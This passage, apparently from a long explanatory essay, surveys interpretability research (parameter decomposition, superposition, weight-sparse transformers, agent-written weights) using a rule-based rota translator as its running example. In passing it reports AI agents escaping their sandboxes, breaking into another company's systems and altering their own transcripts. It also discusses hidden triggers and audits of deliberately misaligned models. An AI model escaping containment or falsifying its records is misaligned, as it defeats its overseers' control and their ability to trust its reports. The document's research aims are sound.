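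There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and most have nothing to do with how the network works. The method therefore looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with the network needing as few of them as possible for any one input. To find these pieces, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second neural network alongside them. This second network gives each piece an importance score g between 0 and 1 for every word fragment in a text. A score of 1 means that weakening the piece at all changes the model's prediction, and a score of 0 means that switching it off makes no difference.

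Training lowers these scores wherever it can. To keep it from scoring every piece as unimportant, the method runs the network with each piece at some strength between its score and 1. A piece with a score of 1 stays fully on, a piece with a score of 0.3 can run at anything from 30% to full strength, and a piece with a score of 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on. If the predictions differ from the original model's, training adjusts the pieces and their scores.

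Because pieces can cancel each other out, the method tries many combinations of strengths. It picks some at random and finds others by an adversarial search. The search calculates how a small change in each strength would affect the predictions, moves every strength in the direction that makes the predictions worse fastest, and repeats this for a set number of steps. If the researchers say a piece is irrelevant to the manager's on-call sentence, the quantifiers should stay in the same order even with strengths chosen by the search.

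### What the pieces are like

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 matrices with about 28 million parameters in total, less than half of the model's parameters. They left out the embedding table, which the model uses to turn text into numbers at the start and numbers into probabilities at the end. The table has about 38.6 million parameters, 768 for each of the 50,277 text fragments in the vocabulary.

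The method used 9,972 of its 38,912 available pieces. On average, the model needs 205 of those 9,972 (2.1%) for each fragment of text. The last layer accounts for 92 of the 205 and the second layer for only 19.

The full set of pieces is roughly as large as the weights it replaces. Each piece consists of between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 pieces in use contain between 15 million and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The saving comes from needing only a small share of the pieces at a time. The 205 pieces for a typical fragment contain at most 800,000 numbers, under 3% of the original.

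There is some evidence that the pieces belong to the model and aren't just products of the method. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, the number in use stayed roughly the same. Transcoders, an older kind of tool that imitates a layer with a large dictionary of simple units, tend to use more units when more are available, splitting broad ones into narrower ones. The pieces also tend to respond to recognisable kinds of text. Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts for which a piece mattered and one for which it didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It did about as well with the pieces as with standard transcoders, once they had filtered out pieces with very low importance scores.

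One of their examples is relevant to the manager's sentence, which contains "there is". It comes from an *attention* layer, which moves information between words. At each word, the layer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, for each earlier word. The better the match, the more information the layer copies from the earlier word. In the model's second layer, one query piece responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It usually matters only if "there", "here" or "it" came earlier, because two key pieces respond to those words and match it. Together, these pieces detect phrases such as "there is a problem" and "it is unusual".

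The detector is crude and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether a later layer would do the job better or whether the model is too small. They also haven't traced how the rest of the network uses the result. Finding the same pieces in a translator would show how it recognises "there is", but not how it decides whether a sentence means one technician for each site or one for all of them.

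### How well the pieces reproduce the model

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model on new text using only the pieces, without the leftover term Δ, and varied which pieces were on:

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Each at a random strength between its importance score and full | 2.84 | 26.9% |
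| Only those with a score above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with a score above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Even with every piece on, the model predicts text slightly worse than the original, because Δ contains something useful. Any set of pieces that adds up to nearly the original weights would do well, so this result doesn't show whether anyone can pick out the pieces that matter. To test that, the researchers keep only the pieces that the method marks as important for each fragment. The lower rows show that the model then predicts text about as well as it did after roughly a tenth of its training.

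This is a good result by the standards of the field. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder recovered a similar share for a single layer of GPT-4, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of their model. But GPT-4 is so much larger that the two results aren't really comparable, and few other papers report the measure. On the small model, the pieces reproduced its predictions better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective.

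The model does much worse when an adversarial search sets the strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage by KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities and is zero if their predictions are identical. After 20 steps of the search it was 0.83, so the original model typically gave the fragments it expected about 2.3 times as much probability as the altered model did. The altered model's text still made some sense. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that ignored the text and gave every fragment the same probability would score at most 10.8, so by then the altered model was confidently predicting the wrong fragments.

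No ordinary request could set the pieces to those strengths, so the breakdown doesn't mean that the model itself would fail in this way. But for a typical fragment the method marks more than 9,700 of the pieces in use as unimportant, and the search shows that some combinations of them matter a great deal. Perhaps each piece has a tiny effect and the search makes these effects add up. To rule out a swap at Harbour, a developer would still have to show that no possible request produces a damaging combination, which the average loss can't show.

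### A single word takes 150 pieces

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of pieces that could produce this prediction on its own, and found a set of six. Four form a path that carries the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost". The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. The six also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

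This small circuit only partly explains the prediction. When Bushnaq and colleagues let an adversarial search set the strengths of the other pieces, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The circuit had done better than the whole model only because it left out everything that favours other words. When they required the circuit to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 pieces. The search could still lower the probability to 0.443, so the larger circuit was also incomplete, and they did not try to explain all 150 pieces. They think many published circuits have the same defect, because most researchers look for the parts that are enough to produce an answer and never test the rest adversarially.

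The small circuits are still informative. The six pieces that produce "his" in "The prince lost his crown" also produce "his" when run on the sentence about the princess. This suggests that the model predicts a male pronoun unless something contradicts it. A translator could have a similar default, such as choosing the per-site reading unless a word like "same" appears, and its developers would want to know about it.

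The model's handling of brackets is closer to a translator's work. After "< u , v" it gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two of the 158 pieces in the full circuit reduces this to 0.046, and the model then favours other closing symbols such as ")". Those two pieces seem to help determine which kind of bracket to close, while others record that one is open. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they have "barely scratched the surface" of the attention computations in this model.

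### Superposition

The method can use more pieces than a matrix has rows or columns. Its designers allow this because of *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern of activity across several neurons and reusing the same neurons in many patterns.

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose a network has to keep track of three unrelated things, and stores each as a pair of activity levels:

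| Concept present | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, the three pairs are arrows at 120 degrees to one another. To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each number in the current activity by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. If only the cat is present, the check for "cat" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5. A network can easily treat negative results as zero, so it gets the right answer for all three concepts. If the cat and the car are present together, their pairs add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for "cat" and "car" each give only 0.5. The arrangement works well when concepts rarely occur together, which is true of most concepts in language. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more nearly independent patterns than it has neurons.

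Anyone who studies these neurons one at a time will be confused, because Neuron B goes up for cars and down for Tuesdays, which have nothing in common. They share a neuron only because there was space, and another network trained on the same data might pair cars with something else. Researchers call a neuron with several apparently unrelated roles *polysemantic*. If superposition is common, most neurons will be polysemantic, and researchers will learn little about the network's concepts from individual neurons. They would first have to separate the overlapping patterns, usually by training a second model such as a sparse autoencoder, and hope that it is accurate.

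### The argument that neurons are already legible

In 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped find some of the best-known evidence for superposition, argued that the field had misread it. His informal essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presents this as a working hypothesis. He began with InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network with a famous neuron that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he explains that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

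Cammarata also reconsidered a circuit he and a colleague found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They had concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. This is a serious objection, because superposition is useful only if the network later separates the concepts. He knows of no other published circuit that appears to combine concepts and then separate them.

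Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames faults in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds of car. Superposition would predict that the smaller networks combine unrelated things in one neuron, but they didn't.

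Cammarata has early estimates for Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts the two ends separately. About 90% of these ends have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Many jobs that look unrelated are extensions of an older one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

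Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed in November with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only about three billion of its 35 billion parameters for any one fragment. This is the model whose loss rose by only 2.9% without the weakest 92% of its neuron activations, which suggests that the strongest activations matter most. They traced what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, and grouped its activations by role. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.

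AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. A judge model used the descriptions to predict which texts would make a neuron fire, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random texts. Tigges and colleagues also switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Agents also used the descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion fragments.

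The last two tests are harder to pass than one based only on whether a description sounds right. The repair test depends on how strongly the neuron fires at each word. A false description is also unlikely to produce record-breaking texts, although an incomplete one might. For example, an agent that described the translator's order part as responding to "sentences about buildings" could write about fire doors on every floor and make the part fire very strongly, without discovering that it responds to the per-site reading.

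### What the critics dispute

Some researchers greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic discovery, but others were unimpressed. *Media Monitor* lists several critics whom MIT Technology Review quoted. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the state of the field.

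Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they refer to different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose main function someone can describe. Hilton means the workings of the whole model, including how strongly each neuron fires, how the network computes that strength, and what thousands of neurons do together. His figure seems to be an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and there is no agreed unit for measuring this kind of understanding. Hilton's subject is more relevant to a translator, because someone who could describe every neuron that responds to "technician", "every" or "site" might still be unable to predict which formula the translator will write.

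Tigges and colleagues also define neurons as units in the layers that process each word separately. Their figures therefore leave out attention, which moves information between words and is presumably essential for relating "a technician" to "every site". Attention accounts for a third of the parameters that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in their model. Researchers on the two Goodfire projects also disagree about the best way to divide a network. Bushnaq and colleagues write that neurons don't always correspond to single interpretable computations, and designed pieces that could cut across neurons. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far.

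Testing on random text also makes the 95% figure easier to achieve. If a neuron responds to Colorado, a judge can reject nearly all random passages because they have nothing to do with it. The judge would find it much harder to predict the neuron's behaviour on a passage about Wyoming, or on one that mentions Colorado in passing. And when a neuron rarely fires, a judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it predicts a firing. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of the rest. In 1,000 ordinary passages, the judge would find the real case but also raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one in 50 of its predictions that the neuron will fire would be correct.

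A short description is also most likely to be incomplete when it comes to rare behaviour. Tigges and colleagues discuss a Colorado neuron with a rare second role involving tornadoes. They report that some neurons really are polysemantic, and that the researchers' descriptions are most precise for the strongest firings, on which the model depends most. A description that covered only a neuron's usual role could score very well on ordinary texts. If the translator had a neuron for place names that also swapped quantifiers at "Harbour", testers would find out only if they included that word in a request of the right form.

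Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying the company or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes tests by other groups more valuable, but it isn't a reason to reject the results.

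### Two laboratories stop aiming for a complete account

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering before this dispute began. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues, announced the change, which had taken place over the previous year. The team now picks problems it considers important for the safety of advanced AI and judges its methods by measurable progress on them. Nanda began a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with an example from Anthropic, whose researchers had studied whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested. Researchers can make progress on a question like that without knowing what most of the network does.

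The team was also dissatisfied with existing tools. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the team's judgement that most techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning. Henry applies this judgement to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, some of which the agents had altered. Their 91-page report doesn't contain the words "interpretability" or "mechanistic". This was partly because the tools were weak, but the investigators also had no access to the main model involved.

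Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more. Another is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on computer systems, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

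Anthropic has had more success with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. AI agents with access to this text were better at finding what was wrong with the model than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing its training data. Anthropic now uses such tools to monitor its models, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

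With these decisions, two of the leading groups are putting less effort into the kind of explanation that "well understood" seems to imply. Both work mainly on large models, so their decisions don't show that a small translator is impossible to explain. Monitors could still help the repair firm by flagging a suspicious request or tracing the cause of a bad rota. But a monitor that catches most problems gives the manager a different kind of assurance from knowing what the translator will do with any request.

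### Are smaller models easier to explain?

A smaller model has the advantage of having fewer pieces to study. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has roughly 10,000. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a translator with seven billion parameters would have about 2.5 million, but nobody knows whether it grows that way. Even 10,000 pieces make about 50 million possible pairs, and a complete account would have to include which of these interact and how.

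There is less evidence that the individual parts become clearer as a model shrinks. If superposition is common, a small model might be harder to read neuron by neuron, because it has to represent its concepts with fewer neurons. Cammarata's image networks suggest that small models remain legible but have broader neurons, which could be a problem in a translator. A neuron that responded identically to "a technician for every site" and "one technician for all the sites" would be easy to describe, but another part of the translator would have to distinguish the two readings. Making the model smaller to help researchers could therefore make its translations worse.

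Cammarata recalls that in a 2023 study by Anthropic, the median neuron in a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The much larger Qwen models look far more legible in 2026, but the tools have improved so much since then that the comparison is only weak evidence of how size affects legibility. The closest thing to a success is Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1, which he calls the first non-trivial network that he feels he mostly understands, but it is an image classifier and contains no language.

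Researchers still can't fully explain some networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, so a low parameter count doesn't guarantee understanding. How the parameters connect may matter more. Some developers therefore train weight-sparse models, in which nearly all the weights are zero.

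## Can a language model be built so that people understand it?

Ordinary training doesn't favour a structure that people can follow, so researchers who analyse a finished model have to work with whatever structure they find. Developers can instead restrict a model from the start by forcing most of its weights to zero, having an AI agent write every weight directly, or replacing the network with a grammar. Tighter restrictions let people say more about the resulting model, but so far they have also reduced how much English it can handle.

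### Forcing most of the weights to zero

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that alternate attention layers with layers of neurons. The layers share a list of numbers for each fragment of text. Each place in the list is a *channel*, and a neuron in an ordinary transformer reads from and writes to every channel. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers that OpenAI trained to have only a few connections per neuron. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

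Their training follows the usual procedure, except that after each adjustment the program keeps only the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if it can keep two weights out of four, (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.7) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). The program keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer over the first half of training. It also limits activity so that only about a quarter of the numbers at each point in the network are nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept across many channels.

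The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. Five of them give an idea of the range:

| Situation in the code | Choice |
|---|---|
| A string that began with a single or double quotation mark | Close it with `'` or `"` |
| A list that may be inside another list | Close with `]` or `]]` |
| A variable that started as a set or as a string | Continue with `.add` or `+=` |
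| A loop that starts with "for" or "while" | Continue with `in` or `:` |
| A command that opens a file with a certain name | Read the file or write to it |

To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every *node* in the network an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, or a single channel at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. A training program set the switches, with one penalty for wrong answers and another for each node left on. Nodes that were switched off were fixed at their average value on ordinary code. The researchers wanted the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer (e^−0.15 ≈ 0.86).

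These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones the same procedure found in ordinary, or *dense*, models that predict code equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit from the model, performance on the task fell sharply, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### Two circuits that a person can follow

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

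1. The first layer of neurons writes to two channels. One is positive at any opening quotation mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. At the point where the string should end, a later attention layer uses the first channel to find the opening mark. It copies the value of the second channel from there, and this value makes the model predict the matching mark.

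Gao and colleagues could draw this circuit without leaving anything out, but it uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network. The other 32 presumably matter for other kinds of code. Some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text and others didn't, so a complete description of the circuit doesn't fully explain what its parts do.

The bracket circuit is more interesting because its explanation led to a discovery. The model has to close a list with one bracket if the list stands alone and with two if it is inside another list. Certain channels become active at every opening bracket. An attention layer averages this activity over all the text so far to measure nesting depth. A later attention layer checks whether this measure is above a threshold, and if so, the model predicts two brackets.

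An average is a poor way to count. If a list is long, the same number of opening brackets produces a lower average. A simplified version with an invented threshold of 0.15 shows what goes wrong:

| Text | Opening brackets | Fragments | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short single list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
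| Short single list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | `]]` (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. Long lists caused errors in the complete model as well as in the circuit extracted from it, and also in dense models of similar ability. Nobody could have predicted these errors from the prompt alone, so the successful predictions are good evidence that the explanation is correct. A firm would want this kind of knowledge about a translator. If the translator tracked the end of a condition in the same way, it might translate a request that listed 40 sites much less reliably than one that listed three.

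Even this account has gaps. Gao and colleagues say they are only "reasonably confident" in it. The channels in the circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the simplified description leaves out another 59 nodes with 1,217 connections. They doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing which task to look for. To trace a translator's circuits this way, researchers would have to think of each task in advance, including the ones it fails at.

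### Readable circuits can be wrong

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on models trained on simple English stories. The sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then used the switching procedure to look for a circuit for a nonsensical task, in which the model should continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The nonsensical task was harder than the real task of choosing "he" or "she", which needed about 10 nodes. But because the procedure can find a circuit for a skill the model doesn't have, it can also misdescribe the model's real skills.

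Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the answer is "him" because it refers to Leo. All the sentences used to find the circuits had one man and one woman, so a circuit could get the right answer either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. To tell these two rules apart, Drori tried sentences with two people of the same gender. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, but many of the circuits gave it almost none, so they followed a different rule from the model.

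The same thing could easily happen with the rota translator. If a firm has only one site, the per-site and shared readings agree. A circuit that researchers found using one-site requests could produce the correct formula for all of those requests without showing which reading the translator uses when there are three sites.

Drori concludes that the method for cutting out circuits is at fault, and that sparse training itself may still be promising. Part of the problem may also come from Drori's decision to set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. This change produced smaller circuits but may have made them less accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits would not pass the strictest tests either.

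The closest study to a translator's work is Sheng and Fu's *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026). They trained dense and sparse models to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean. One task is to prove "p and q" when both are already known. A harder one is to prove "(p and q) or r", which uses the same step inside another. They tested whether a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights at zero used the same circuit, scoring the overlap between their sets of attention components from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.67 when a fixed order broke ties between equally important components, and 0.03 with random tie-breaking.

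Sheng and Fu also found that some parts of the circuit for a combined proof belong to none of the circuits for the separate steps. When they removed these extra parts from a sparse model, its accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while its accuracy on the separate steps stayed above 99%. So separate explanations of "and" and "or" would not explain how the model handles a statement containing both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi saw this weakness in studying one circuit at a time.

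### A description for each weight

Researchers can avoid choosing tasks in advance by studying the weights one at a time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero in sparse models from Gao and colleagues and from Drori to see where the predictions changed. A language model then used those places to write a short rule for when each weight matters. According to the rule for one weight in the Python model, the weight matters when the current word is "import" or "from".

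They tested each rule on text that the language model hadn't seen. With the weight switched off everywhere else, they restored it only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They then restored it only where the rule did not apply. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse),

where recovery is the share of the loss that the first change repaired and inverse is the share that the second repaired. A weight counted as interpretable if the score was at least 0.75 and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The limit of half excludes a rule such as "always", which would recover everything and explain nothing.

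The paper's abstract says that 12% to 31% of the weights in the sparse models have a short description of this kind. Its results depend a good deal on how strict the test is:

| Model | Passed on one new sample of text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text | 5.0% | 0.4% |

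These figures exclude weights that are zero, which need no explanation. Even on the strictest test, the sparse models do at least six times as well as the dense ones. The true share may be higher, because more capable language models wrote better rules and the rules were limited to short computer functions that look at nearby words.

That last restriction matters for a translator. Most of the successful rules depend on a single word, and few depend on words more than two or three positions away. In the manager's sentence, "a" and "every" are five words apart, and the translator has to relate them to choose the order of the quantifiers. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the weight computes. Someone could know that a weight matters at the word "every" without knowing whether it favours the per-site formula or the shared one.

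### What understanding costs

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about one researcher-day on each. If a translator depended on 1,000 behaviours of that size, one person would need more than four years to explain them all, not counting the time needed to work out how they interact. AI agents could now do much of this work, but someone would still have to check it.

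A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is mainly because computer chips multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly but gain little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Gao and colleagues think that better software could reduce the gap but that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones.

They also found that, if the total size of the model stays the same, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. This is encouraging, but it stopped working well in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Tens of millions is at most about 1% of the number of weights in a seven-billion-parameter translator. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review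 of the field, still lists this limit and the cost of training as unsolved.

Restricting how many neurons can be active takes less compute than restricting the weights. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active can affect the output at any point in the text. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages where the neuron fires from passages where it doesn't 86.6% of the time. For neurons in a dense model with the same loss, the figure was 60.5%, and guessing would give 50%. For most of the individual predictions they examined, a few neurons were enough to reproduce the model's answer, with a median of 12.

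They trained 35 versions and found that the loss roughly follows

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

where M is the width of the neuron layers relative to the rest of the network and K is the number of neurons that can be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide brings it back down. On this evidence, readable neurons cost fairly little. But the attention layers in this model are ordinary ones, and nobody has shown that the formula holds for models that can do more than tell stories.

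Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a model of roughly the right size for a translator. The company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, which has eight billion parameters, to route its predictions through a library of more than 33,000 named concepts. A program labelled over a trillion fragments of training text with these concepts, and training taught the model to use them. (*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tests related designs, but on models of only 5 to 10 million parameters.) The score that Steerling-8B gives to each possible next word is an exact sum:

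score of a word = contributions of the named concepts + a remainder.

If a translator worked like this, its developers could see that a concept labelled "statements about every member of a group" had contributed most to the score for ∀. They could also reduce that concept's strength and calculate beforehand how the score would change.

According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of similar open models on average, although those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. They also trained models of many sizes and found that adding concepts reduced performance by a small amount that stayed roughly constant as the models grew. This seems to contradict the experience with sparse weights, but Madsen and colleagues have a much more modest aim, and state that they do not claim people can understand the entire model. The part that handles concepts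 contains 4% of the parameters, and the other 96% determine how strongly each concept applies. The developers of a translator would learn that the concept for ∀ was strong, but not why the network had arrived at the per-site reading, or whether it would do the same at Harbour.

A concept's label can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would still be exact, and predictions about the effect of changing the concept would still be correct, but a person who relied on the label would misunderstand what the model was using.

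### Weights that an AI agent writes by hand

Nobody knows what a model's weights are for because they come from training. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta and colleagues gave an AI agent a small transformer with no weights filled in, and told it to write the weights in code, test the result and improve it. They forbade any kind of training and required the agent to explain what it was doing with each change. A second agent checked the code afterwards.

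Claude Opus 5.5 wrote models for 13 tasks that have exact answers, including multiplication, sorting, finding the smallest prime factor and rewriting dates. Every model was right on all 2,000 new examples. Claude usually reached full accuracy early and spent most of its time making the model smaller. The smallest accurate models had a median of 166 parameters.

One of the models finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by a method known since antiquity. It replaces the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) and repeats this until one number is zero. For 84 and 36, the steps are:

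(84, 36) → (48, 36) → (12, 36) → (24, 12) → (12, 12) → (0, 12) → (12, 0)

The answer is 12. Each replacement needs only three neurons, and the model performs it 1,000 times. Anyone who knows this can work out why the model succeeds on numbers of up to three digits. The slowest pair is 999 and 1, which takes exactly 1,000 steps. This global explanation also shows where the method would fail on larger numbers.

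Rewriting dates is the task closest to a translator's job. The model turns "march 3rd 2021" into 2021-03-03 and accepts nine common date formats. It translates a very small part of English faithfully, which is possible because somebody could list the formats.

No such list exists for most of what people do with language. For four tasks with ordinary sentences, the agent wrote much larger models of around 190,000 parameters. The one that judges whether a film review is positive looks for 1,515 word patterns, reverses the positive ones that follow a negation, and adds up the evidence. Another sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, using about 400 patterns in a fixed order of priority, and was right 87.3% of the time. The agent also described which questions this model will get wrong, which no one can do as well for most trained models. For example, the model mistakes long questions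 beginning "what is the" for requests for a definition.

To test the explanations, a fresh session of the agent tried to rebuild each model from a description of at most 200 words. The rebuilt models for the 13 exact tasks were all perfectly accurate, but so were the models written by a session that received no description, because the agent already knew how to do tasks such as multiplication. The models' sizes do show that the descriptions were informative. The rebuilt models had on average 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while the models written without a description had 2,043 times as many. On the language tasks, the errors of the rebuilt models had a correlation of 0.74 with those of the originals, compared with 0.51 without a description.

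A description that is good enough for an AI agent may still be hard for a person to understand. According to the description of the multiplication model, for example, an attention layer can act as an exponential function if one of its inputs is about 10¹⁷ times as strong as the others, but the model fails if the computer rounds its numbers to the usual precision. The instruction to make models small may have encouraged tricks like this. Mehta and colleagues note that the method depends on the agent explaining its changes honestly, and that stronger agents will need continued checking. A hidden trigger for "Harbour" would be hard to fit into a model with 166 parameters, but not into one with 190,000.

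### Why paraphrase matters

The agent did reasonably well on three of the four language tasks. The fourth task was to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and its models did worse on it than a program that always gives the most common answer.

This failure matters because a faithful translator would make the task easy. It would translate both sentences into logic, and another program would check whether the formulas were equivalent. So if nobody can write the weights of a model that recognises paraphrases, nobody can write the weights of a translator for the same range of sentences.

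The manager's request shows why word patterns are not enough:

- "For every site there is a technician on call" and "no site may be without someone to phone" ask for the same thing but have only one important word in common.
- "For every site there is a technician on call" and "there is a technician on call for every site" have exactly the same words, but the second can mean that one person covers all the sites.

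A model that compares words would accept the second pair and reject the first. To judge the pairs correctly, it would need to work out how the words in each sentence relate to one another, but Mehta and colleagues report that the agent never built more than a few stages of simple rules. The test used sentences on many subjects, so a model that only had to recognise paraphrases of rota requests might do better. But its author would then have to restrict what people can say, which is how translators worked before neural networks.

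### A translator made of rules

A rule-based translator consists of a grammar and a dictionary. The grammar lists the sentence patterns that the translator accepts and gives a formula for each. Two patterns are enough for the on-call request:

| Pattern | Formula |
|---|---|
| For every K there is an L that is R it | ∀k ∃l R(l, k) |
| One and the same L is R every K | ∃l ∀k R(l, k) |

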